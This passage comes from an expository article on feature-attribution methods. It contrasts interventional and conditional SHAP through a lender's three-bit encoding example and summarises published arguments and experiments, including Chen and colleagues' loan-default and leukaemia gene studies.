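Underneath these technical choices is a dispute about what an explanation should describe. Interventional SHAP, the version FourierSHAP computes, can mix values from different people into an impossible applicant. Conditional SHAP averages only over people who share the known values. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent, but not on the lender's three bits. For a homeowner, with the three answers equally common, the SHAP values are:

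| Version and rule | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, "bit 1 on" | 4/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Interventional, "bits 2 and 3 off" | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Conditional, either rule | 7/9 | 5/18 | 5/18 |

Interventional SHAP shows which bits the code reads. Conditional SHAP can't distinguish the rules, because it uses only the three possible patterns. For the rule "bit 1 on", it also credits bit 2, because learning that an applicant doesn't rent raises the chance that she owns. Each row adds up to 4/3, so reporting one total for housing avoids the problem. This doesn't help when separate features are correlated.

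*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, names advocates on both sides. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum object that conditional values confuse association with causation. For example, if a model copies x₂, and x₁ agrees with x₂ 90 per cent of the time, then when both are yes, conditional SHAP gives x₁ a value of 0.4 and x₂ only 0.6. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the result misleading in a very similar example. Supposedly impossible inputs can also occur. Some software encodes an unknown category as 000, and the rule "bit 1 on" rejects that input while the rule "bits 2 and 3 off" approves it. The lender would learn this only from an explanation of the code.

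Aas, Jullum and Løland take the other side for risk management, arguing that testing a model on inputs the data never contains can produce implausibly large attributions for correlated features. The training data has no patterns like 110, so a network's output there may be an accident of training. The masked film reviews raised the same concern. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that credit for features the model doesn't use can even be welcome, because it can reveal stand-ins like the postcode in the audit example. But conditional SHAP requires a model of how the features depend on each other, and any errors in that model carry over to the explanation.

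In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between conditional and interventional SHAP depends on the application. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP gave credit to body mass index, which the model didn't use, and interventional SHAP gave it none. They then tested each version on a task meant to suit it.

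The first was a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, the experiment set up to ten features to their average values, starting with the one SHAP ranked highest. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much more. This is almost guaranteed, since for a linear model interventional SHAP measures exactly the effect of setting one feature to its average. The experiment also assumes that an applicant can change one feature while the others stay the same.

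For the second task, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than interventional SHAP did, because conditional SHAP also gave credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had left out. This is useful to a biologist looking for genes to test, who cares more about the disease than about one regression. Chen and colleagues also tried changing the model to an Elastic Net regression, which spreads weight over correlated genes so that interventional SHAP can credit them too.

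Others have looked for a compromise. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* keeps the interventions but limits them to plausible inputs, and *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the Shapley value in a way that covers both versions. The Hoeffding decomposition needs the model's outputs only on inputs that occur, but it is guaranteed to give unused inputs zero only when every combination is possible, and then there are no impossible inputs to avoid. On the lender's three bits, where the two sides disagree, its answer depends on the penalty.
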